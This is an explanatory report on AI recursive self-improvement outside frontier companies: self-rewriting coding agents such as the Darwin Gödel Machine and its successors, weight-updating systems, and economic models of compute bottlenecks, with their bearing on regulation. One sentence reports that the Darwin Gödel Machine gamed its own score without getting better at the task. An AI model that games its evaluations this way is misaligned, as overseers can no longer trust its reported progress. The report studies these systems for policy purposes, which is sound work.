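# Whether restrictions on AI self-improvement can reach open-weight models and academic research

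## What is AI self-improvement, and who pursues it outside the largest companies?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a more capable system, which then does the same work better. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained mostly theoretical for decades, but AI companies now give a growing share of their research to their own models, and governments and some of the companies have proposed limits on the practice. Most of the proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Academics, small firms and hobbyists also build self-improving systems, and limits written for a few large companies may not reach them.

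According to the *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI agents at the companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Outsiders can't easily see how much this speeds up progress, but METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has tried to estimate it for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years, and that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

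People disagree about whether that already counts as RSI. Some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only for AI that does the work fully autonomously, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). AISI uses the narrow sense, full automation with no human intervention needed. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records the same split among observers of researchers who use AI tools. Some see the start of Good's loop, while others see only people using tools. This vagueness is a serious problem for a law, because the broad sense covers nearly everyone who writes AI code with an AI assistant, and the narrow sense may cover nobody.

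People want a law because better AI could speed up the research that improves AI. If capability C grows in proportion to itself, dC/dt = kC, growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain every year. If better systems also speed up the research that improves them, the percentage gain itself rises with C. In the simplest case, dC/dt = kC², the solution C₀/(1 − kC₀t) reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(kC₀). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, discusses this hyperbolic growth but warns against taking it literally, because in finite systems frictions typically slow the growth long before the singularity and bend the curve into an S. Nobody knows where that bend comes for AI research. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that such growth would start at all. In Live Science's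 *Could AI ever build itself?* he objects that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware, and test the result exhaustively in the real world.

### What the system changes

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. During training, a computer feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than its first training took. Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A training-compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban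 applies.

Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training code and data are public.

An agent is a model surrounded by a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is ordinary program code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and calls it in a loop until the task is finished. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a pair, a model with parameters, or weights, θ and a scaffold Σ. Self-improvement is an update to θ or Σ that the agent itself brings about. Which of the two changes matters for oversight, because scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, while weight changes are slower but produce more stable gains that carry over to other tasks.

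A coding agent can improve its own scaffold, the tools and instructions around the model. It attempts a set of programming problems, reads the logs of its failures, writes itself a better search tool or a more precise instruction, and runs the problems again. If the score goes up, the change stays. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, follows this general pattern while its weights stay frozen. The loop involves only inference and editing text files, so there is no training run to measure.

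There is presumably a limit to what rewriting the scaffold can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) offers a theoretical model in which the frozen model sets that limit. The paper distinguishes scaffold rewriting from two things that people often group with it. Spending more inference on a problem only searches within what the model and scaffold can already do, while updating the weights during use can raise the limit. An auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will therefore catch the weight updates but miss the scaffold rewriting.

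With fine-tuning, the system changes the model's weights. It might generate a thousand solutions, discard those that fail a test, and train on the rest. Or it might run the experiments that a human engineer would run. In a 2026 study described by Live Science, a system called A-Evolve-Training tried to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters (weights). Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results of each round to choose its next experiments. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly. A developer can also combine the two approaches. *SIA* (2026) presents a single system that edits its scaffold and updates its model's weights.

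The most ambitious target is a new model trained from scratch. This takes far more than adjusting an existing model's weights, because someone has to choose the architecture, gather the data, plan the training run and pay for the computers. AI can do some of this work even if people do the rest. For example, Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already curate or create training data for the next generation.

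In autonomous successor training, the form of AI self-improvement that most alarms people who want limits, an AI system plans and carries out the training of its successor with little or no human direction. Rewriting a scaffold does not count, however autonomous the agent, because no model is trained. Fine-tuning is a borderline case. An agent that fine-tunes a copy of its own weights and then hands its work over to the copy has, on a literal reading, trained a successor, though on a far smaller scale than a frontier company's next flagship model. The clear case is a new model trained from scratch, so a legislator who wants the rule to cover fine-tuned copies too would have to say so explicitly.

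### Who directs the work

AI self-improvement also varies in how much people direct it. In November 2026, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself, distinguished between weak and strong recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. This is extremely common: Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for more railway, and programmers write software with software. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with humans, who pass on a civilisation to their children but do not design their children's brains.

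On this reading, METR's result for Anthropic is good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that the people specifying them were very often human researchers pursuing objectives set by human managers. He would forbid companies to hand control of development to AI, and he would subject the largest companies to audits and embedded outside evaluators, but he opposes a ban on using AI as an input to better AI. Ball's employer has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between weak and strong recursion is still a good one. One can accept it and still think that weak recursion at a large enough scale needs tighter rules than he proposes. Ball himself concedes that weak recursion could bring faster capability gains over the next year or so than any seen so far.

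Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, introduce a taxonomy of RSI-relevant activity in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. It is more systematic than Ball's two-way split, but their main finding fits his distinction: several frontier companies report that AI generates most of their new code, yet no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The finding covers only disclosed systems, so a company could be well past this point without outsiders knowing. According to the researchers, no systematic reporting exists on how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much model improvement comes from AI's ideas.

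There are also many degrees of recursion between weak and strong. A preprint by researchers in China, reported by Live Science, proposes five levels. At the lower levels, people lead the development. At higher levels, systems identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve how they improve themselves. Anthropic's practice seems to fall somewhere in the middle of any such scale. The company said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times, this means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. If that share approaches 100%, the change from weak to strong recursion may be too gradual to date.

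Ball has large companies in mind, and his terms are hard to apply to small projects. Suppose a student leaves an agent to rewrite its own scaffold over a weekend, and nobody checks it until Monday. The agent plans, makes, tests and adopts the changes itself. If the new version of the scaffold counts as a successor, strong recursion has already happened, on a laptop and without much danger. If it does not count, Ball's claim that strong recursion has never occurred holds, but his category leaves out the most common kind of self-improvement outside the big companies. He surely intends the second reading. Either way, autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, and a rule based only on autonomy would cover the student's project.

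*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 separately by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. A person may review each change, an automatic signal such as a test suite may approve changes while people audit the outcomes, or the system may generate, check and apply its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the papers fall into the second group. The paper also distinguishes bounded improvement, which is measured against a fixed external standard, from open-ended improvement, in which the system modifies the standard as well. Chen, Wang and Qu believe the safety stakes lie mostly in open-ended improvement. They found little of it, but they note that work inside frontier companies is visible only through what those companies choose to publish.

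### Four cases outside the frontier companies

This literature is growing very quickly. In the core part of their collection, Chen and colleagues counted fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Their searches favoured recent and busy topics, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain, but there is little reason to doubt that the field is growing. Researchers can contribute without a famous employer. The survey by Ren and colleagues, for example, comes from Jilin University in China, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and a few other institutions, and it lists one author as an independent researcher.

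Four cases cover most of what the diffuse actors do, together with the supplier on whom many of them depend.

The first is a university group with a self-improving coding agent. The group writes a scaffold, connects it to a model that it either downloads or rents, and lets the agent revise the scaffold, using a public set of programming problems to test it. The group does not train any models. It has an employer and usually a funder, and it intends to publish the method and the code.

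Hobbyists can also attempt self-improvement with a single graphics card, the kind of chip that gamers buy for video games and that also handles a model's arithmetic well. One card is enough to run a small open-weight model at home, let an agent built on it rewrite its own code, and fine-tune the model a little. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others have experimented for years with getting AI models to train and improve new ones. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that such efforts have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. An amateur with one card is unlikely to achieve soon what Karpathy has not. Amateurs are still hard to regulate, because they need no one's permission and leave few traces.

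A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model has more money and a commercial reason to keep going. It has an agent propose training data and settings, keeps whatever raises the score on its customers' tasks, and repeats. Each round may be cheap, but the finished product builds on the original developer's enormous training run, which the start-up may know little about.

The fourth case is a laboratory that releases weights and is outside the jurisdiction of the government writing the rule. It may itself count as a frontier developer. Interest in RSI is not confined to American companies. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that Japan's Sakana AI has set up a research group for it, the RSI Lab. A foreign laboratory that also publishes its weights matters both for its own research and because start-ups, hobbyists and often university groups build on those weights.

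The four differ in how a regulator could reach them, if it could at all. The laboratory's training run may be large enough to exceed a compute threshold, but the laboratory answers to another government. The start-up has a registered office and customers, but its fine-tuning may use too little compute to meet any threshold. The university group has an employer and a funder who could ask to see the experiment before it starts. The hobbyist has at most a contract with a model provider, and not even that once the weights are on a disk at home.

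## What have academic and hobbyist self-improving systems achieved?

University groups have built coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds and solve far more programming problems than they did before. By November 2026 such an experiment could cost as little as $8. The gains are harder to interpret than they look, because the starting agents were often crude and some of the improvement disappears on a different set of problems.

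### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Sakana AI (Zhang, Hu et al., *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real coding agent, so the DGM tries each change and measures the result.

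It starts with one simple agent, which consists of a frozen commercial model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. A fixed rule draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children. Every agent has some chance.
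2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark problems. Promising agents get more, up to 200 on one of the two benchmarks.
5. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. It does not have to beat its parent.

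The admission rule is deliberately lenient because a change that lowers the score now may make a better change possible later. In one run, the best agent descended from two agents that scored below their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes problems in existing Python projects. In Polyglot, it mostly writes solutions from scratch in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the problems and its best descendant solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 by the usual estimate.

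Claude's weights never changed, so all the improvement came from the code around the model. The DGM added the ability to view a file by lines instead of all at once, to replace a single string instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best one. These are ordinary techniques, and the gain from the last one comes partly from extra inference. The starting agent was also deliberately minimal, so much of the improvement was catching up to existing agents. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but it remained behind the best closed ones.

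The Polyglot result also shows how selection can inflate a score, because the top score on a small test is partly luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems that the DGM used to compare its agents, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Recursion, in which better agents make better edits, can account for about 11 points of the DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), which tabulates the DGM's published results, gives a score of 39% for a version in which the original agent makes every edit, so the other 19 points needed no recursion. A version without the archive, which always edits its latest working self, reached only 23%, so keeping old versions apparently mattered more than recursion did.

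The DGM has also reportedly gamed its own score, raising the measurement without getting better at the task behind it.

Most of the improvements carried over to other settings. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. The same evolved scaffold scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the scaffold evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot scaffold brought a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

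The DGM cannot change the rules people wrote for choosing parents and keeping the archive, or the procedure they wrote for turning failure logs into proposals. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), that procedure suits only coding benchmarks and limits the DGM in other fields. *Hyperagents* presents a successor that can rewrite the procedure too.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The DGM is more likely to choose high-scoring agents as parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a high score is a poor guide to choosing parents, because an agent may be good at fixing bugs but bad at producing improved versions of itself. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the correlation between a DGM agent's own score and the best score among its descendants was 0.29 to 0.41, depending on how the agents are weighted.

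Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which like the DGM appeared at ICLR 2026, scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It estimates the agent's promise as S/(S + F), where S is the number of tests the whole clade has passed and F the number it has failed. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests but its descendants pass only 12 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 40. The DGM would be more likely to build on A. HGM gives A 18/50, or 36%, and B 34/50, or 68%, so it will usually build on B. Wang and colleagues compared this kind of estimate with the descendants' best scores, excluding results that would have revealed those scores, and found correlations between 0.51 and 0.78.

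HGM also chooses its tests more carefully. The DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of problems as soon as it is created. HGM decides after each single test whether to run another or create a new agent, and it creates one whenever the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, and it has run few further tests on those that failed their first few problems.

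Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of a clade's potential would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The result assumes, among other things, that finding proofs uses no resources. HGM only estimates this potential from test results, so the proof does not guarantee that HGM's changes are improvements.

HGM is clearly faster than the DGM and perhaps slightly better. Both began with the same agent and had 800 tests. On the 60 SWE-bench problems, HGM raised the score from 40.0% to 56.7% in 517 CPU-hours, while the DGM raised it to 53.3% in 1,231. On Polyglot, HGM raised the score from 20.3% to 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours, while the DGM reached 27.1% in 2,385. The time saving is convincing, but the difference in quality on SWE-bench is not, because HGM solved only two more problems than the DGM (34 against 32). All the experiments together, including the runs of rival methods,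 cost about $5,000.

A longer run of 8,000 tests, covering all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%, or 41 more problems solved. On problems from a related benchmark that HGM had not used, the new scaffold scored 40.1% and the old one 34.8%, a gain about two-thirds as large. SWE-agent, a leading hand-built agent, scored 39.6% on those problems with the same model. Wang and colleagues call their result human-level agent design, which seems fair for this narrow task.

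### Cheaper runs in 2026

In the DGM and HGM, each edit starts from a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, the MGM, that often gives the editing agent two attempts to compare. These may be the same agent's attempts at two problems, which can reveal a recurring weakness, or two agents' attempts at the same problem, which can show what the more successful agent did differently.

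Liu and colleagues ran an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, so they needed no commercial model provider for these runs. With a budget of 200 tests and 24 self-edits, MGM improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on a subset of Polyglot in about 40 hours, and from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench problems in about 96 hours. With the same budget, HGM reached 77.9% on the Polyglot subset and 73.3% on the SWE-bench problems. The Polyglot run used about 320 chip-hours, which would cost about $960 at $3 per chip-hour.

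MGM's gains also transferred to other problems. The scaffold from the Polyglot run raised the same model's score from 16.7% to 26.7% on problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench, and from 41.7% to 55.0% on problems in other programming languages. HGM's scaffold slightly lowered the first score and barely raised the second. Liu and colleagues concede that they could afford few independent runs, so another run might give different results.

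The most recent comparison is less favorable to the test-driven methods. It comes from the Jilin and KAUST researchers who wrote the survey that treats an agent as a pair of weights and scaffold. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 17 November 2026) reports reruns of the DGM and HGM on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model. A DGM run cost about $45 and took 43 hours, and an HGM run cost about $30 and took 16 hours. The DGM run cost roughly one five-hundredth as much as the original, although the new experiment used a different benchmark and a far cheaper model.

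On the 60 SWE-bench Pro problems that guided the agents' evolution, scores rose from 60.0% to 86.7% with the DGM and to 88.3% with HGM. Scores barely changed on the other two benchmarks. The starting agent scored 64.0% on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, while the DGM's agents scored 63.3% and 62.7%, and HGM's scored 65.3% and 64.7%. With a different model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus, the gains partly carried over, but Ren and colleagues ran the DGM and HGM only once each with that model.

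ELITE is a self-improvement method that uses no benchmark scores during evolution. The agent makes seven separately modified versions of the same parent program, reads them, and combines the compatible parts into one descendant. Automatic checks confirm only that the new program works, not how well it scores. With DeepSeek's model, a run cost about $8 and took 4.9 hours. ELITE reached 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly less than its rivals, but it also rose to 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot. Without the automatic checks, the average across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the unmodified agent's 62.7%.

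Overfitting to the particular problems in their test probably explains part of the DGM's and HGM's gains. But ELITE received no scores, and it also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere. The starting scaffold may have had a weakness that hurt it especially on those problems, and any method that fixed that weakness would have looked impressive.

The gains also don't depend on a weak model or a bare scaffold. Ren and colleagues applied ELITE to mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. These gains are smaller, but they start from a much higher baseline. They come from a single run.

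### Changing weights and training code

All the systems described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) of MIT, presents SEAL, a system that changes them. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material, typically a list of implications of the text. A fine-tuning step trains a small set of additional weights on this material, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without access to the text. If it does better than before, the original model learns to write more material of that kind.

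Accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and SEAL's training material worked better than material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a second experiment, Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.2 1B chose its own training settings and variations of the examples for visual puzzles. It answered correctly in 72.5% of its attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose and none without fine-tuning. However, the evaluation used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. The best settings people had found still did better.

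*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that in SEAL the model supplies only data and settings, while people fix the rule that turns them into new weights. In the puzzle test, each update also started from the same model, so that experiment cannot show whether improvements would accumulate over many rounds.

Hobbyists got a simpler tool in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch. His launch post, which Garry's List reproduces, describes about 630 lines of code for training a small language model on a single graphics card. A person writes instructions in a text file, and an AI agent edits the training code, where it may change the model's architecture, the training algorithm or any of the settings. The agent then trains a model for exactly five minutes and keeps the change if it lowers the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts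 text outside its training data. Five-minute runs allow at most twelve experiments an hour, or almost a hundred in a night.

The evidence of what autoresearch achieves is mostly anecdotal. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes in 12 hours to nanochat, the larger project that Karpathy cut down to make autoresearch, and that these changes lowered the loss without slowing training. Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch* reports that Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, claimed a 19% improvement on a model of his own after one night. That figure means little unless we know how well tuned the model was beforehand.

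Autoresearch automates AI research, but it is not recursive in the strict sense. Each five-minute run produces a model far too small to replace the agent that designed it, so the agent is no better after a night of runs. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy told his followers that many agents should work in parallel on small models and promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger ones.

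People also run self-modifying personal assistants at home, such as Hermes Agent, which accumulate their own notes and tools. Measuring how much such an agent has improved requires keeping the old version and giving both versions the same tasks. Without that comparison, an owner may feel that the agent has got better when the owner has simply become better at using it.

### Whether the gains continue

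Ren and colleagues analysed one ELITE run in detail. The first accepted change raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The remaining eight generations added 5 points in total, and half of the ten generations produced no accepted change. This pattern is the opposite of the accelerating growth that worries people about RSI, and it fits the idea that a frozen model limits what its scaffold can do. In the run with Claude Opus 5.5, however, most of the gain came after the first accepted change.

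Further self-modification sometimes restarts a stalled search. *Organon* (2026) presents an agent for scientific discovery that revised itself a median of 11 times per run. In seven runs, the agent found no improvement on the starting program until it had changed itself. In others, it spent a long later stage of the search refining an already strong solution. Its revisions in those runs were mostly aimed at getting past plateaus, several of which ended after specific revisions.

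A plateau can also come from the benchmark, because an agent that already solves 93% of it has little room to show improvement. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the DGM would keep improving in a longer run. Runs now cost tens of dollars instead of thousands, so many more people can afford to test this.

The table gives percentages of problems solved before and after self-improvement, except for autoresearch.

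| System | What changed | Gain | Cost | Model | Continued, levelled off or transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, Zhang and colleagues | Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified 20.0 to 50.0; Polyglot 14.2 to 30.7 | Two weeks and about $22,000 for a SWE-bench run | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot tests | Transferred to other models; between benchmarks, strongly in one direction and weakly in the other |
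| HGM, Wang and colleagues | Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified 53.2 to 61.4 | About $5,000 for all experiments and rival methods | OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | About two-thirds of the gain carried over to unseen problems |
| MGM, Liu and colleagues | Scaffold | Polyglot subset 50.8 to 93.2; SWE-bench subset 68.3 to 78.3 | 40 and 96 hours on eight H100s | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Transferred to other benchmarks and models |
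| DGM and HGM reruns, Ren and colleagues | Scaffold | SWE-bench Pro subset 60.0 to 86.7 (DGM) and 88.3 (HGM) | About $45 and $30 a run | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hardly any transfer to other benchmarks |
| ELITE, Ren and colleagues | Scaffold | SWE-bench Pro subset 60.0 to 85.6 | About $8 a run | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Transferred in part; nearly levelled off after the first accepted change in one run |
| SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues | Weights | Visual puzzles 20 to 72.5 | Fine-tuning of a model with 1 billion parameters | Meta's Llama 3.2 1B | Worked on eight held-out puzzles; updates did not build on one another |
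| Autoresearch, Noqta | Training code of a small model | 19% better validation score, by one user's account | One night | The user's own small model | A single overnight result |

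## Does dangerous self-improvement need frontier-scale compute?

How much actors outside the frontier companies matter depends largely on whether AI progress is limited by ideas or by computing power. If good ideas can replace large experiments, a university group using AI systems as researchers could in principle start a loop of improvements that overtakes the frontier companies, and rules that cover only those companies would miss it. If every promising idea has to pass a test that needs a lot of compute, whoever has the most chips stays ahead, and a regulator who monitors a few data centres sees most of the danger. The cheap scaffold experiments at universities can't settle which is true, because they improved the code around models that someone else had trained at great cost.

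### Labour and compute

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. AI research has two main inputs. Research labour, L, is the thinking and coding, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute, K, is the computing power for experiments, as opposed to the power that goes into the final training run of a new model or into serving customers. Research output, Y, is then

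Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour, and r governs how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r), is easier to interpret. When s is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips with more or better researchers. When s is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds everything back. At exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a).

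Suppose labour and compute have equal weight (a = 0.5) and both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then multiplies research labour by ten while compute stays the same. With s = 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. With s = 2.5, r is 0.6 and output rises to (0.5 × 10^0.6 + 0.5)^(1/0.6), or about 4.6.

| Elasticity s | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
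|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.5 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

Even an infinite number of brilliant AI researchers would only double the laboratory's output if s = 0.5, whereas adding researchers always helps a lot if s = 2.5.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what a small group could do. Suppose it has as much research labour as a frontier company (L = 10 for both) but a thousandth of the compute. At s = 2.5 the group produces about 69% as much research as the company, and at s = 0.5 about 0.1%. Equal labour is a generous assumption, though, because AI systems that do research need chips too. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their own systems with roughly 10,000 times more compute than outsiders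 do. A hobbyist is short of both labour and compute, and a group with a thousandth of each produces a thousandth of the research whatever s is. A high elasticity helps groups that have many researchers but few chips.

### Opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate s using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this period. The more the companies responded by increasing compute per employee, the more interchangeable compute and researchers must be. They regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of the wage to the price of compute, and took the slope as their estimate of s. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

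Whitfill and Wu's baseline model gave an elasticity of s = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But raw compute may be the wrong measure if researchers need experiments near the scale of the best current models, because the same chips can run fewer such experiments as frontier models grow. Their frontier-experiments model instead counts these experiments as x × (research compute ÷ training compute), where x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of the frontier scale is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. This model gave s = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

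The two results contradict each other because, relative to wages, raw compute became cheaper while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive.

Neither number deserves much confidence, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The baseline model has the better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the model were correct. The frontier-experiments model has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never varies in their data, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

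The baseline is also less certain than its standard error suggests. With data only from 2020 onwards, s falls to 1.49, and with a different calculation of compute prices it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the second result qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 makes the inputs complements. In practice, it would take a long time for a value just below 1 to hold research back. With a = 0.5 and s = 0.89, ten times the labour still gives 2.9 times the output, and output can rise to about 270 times its starting level.

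### When the loop feeds itself

Easy substitution is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves according to

dA/dt = θA^φ Y^λ

where Y is the research output from the production function and θ is a constant. The exponent φ says whether past progress makes the next proportional improvement easier (above 1) or harder (below 1) to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. The model supposes that AI can fully replace human researchers, so better algorithms mean more AI researchers on the same chips. The number of chips stays constant. Growth then becomes explosive if:

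- φ + λ > 1, when s is above 1;
- φ + aλ > 1, when s is exactly 1;
- φ > 1, when s is below 1.

If φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, values chosen only for illustration, the sum is 1.2 when s is above 1, so growth explodes, but 0.85 when s = 1 and a = 0.5, so it doesn't. When s is below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1 for growth to explode. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI. They think φ + λ could exceed 1, but the evidence is mixed.

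*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by two researchers at METR and seven other economists, studies the feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. In a note about the paper, the two METR researchers ask whether this feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Their model breaks the feedback into separate effects. The most uncertain is how much an increase in a model's capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress, where the elasticity matters a great deal. A shortage of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments could stop an acceleration, but the two researchers don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one. They call the paper's parameter estimates very loose and a first draft.

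### A fixed capability gets cheaper

The evidence is better on how much compute it takes to reproduce an existing capability. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about 3 a year. Estimates for language models are similar or perhaps higher, but they cover a shorter period and are less certain. A more recent estimate, which combines many benchmarks, is a factor of about 6 a year. Better hardware also increases compute per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

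Together, these figures imply that the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall by a factor of 4.5 to 9 each year. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.1 million in three years at the slower rate, and about $140,000 at the faster one.

Running a model gets cheaper too. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the compute cost of a fixed workload to fall by a factor of at least 4 a year. At that rate, a $1 billion workload would cost about $250,000 after six years and $15,000 after eight. The price customers pay for a fixed benchmark score has fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one estimate and 13 in another. Some of that drop comes from price competition, which can't continue forever.

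These averages may be too optimistic for small budgets, because an improvement can work at one scale and fail at another. Whitfill and Wu remark that an algorithm suited to GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, might be bad for the much larger GPT-4. The same doubt applies to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. 4o4-ai notes in its summary of a METR analysis of the contest that what works for a model with 124 million parameters may differ substantially from what matters above 100 billion.

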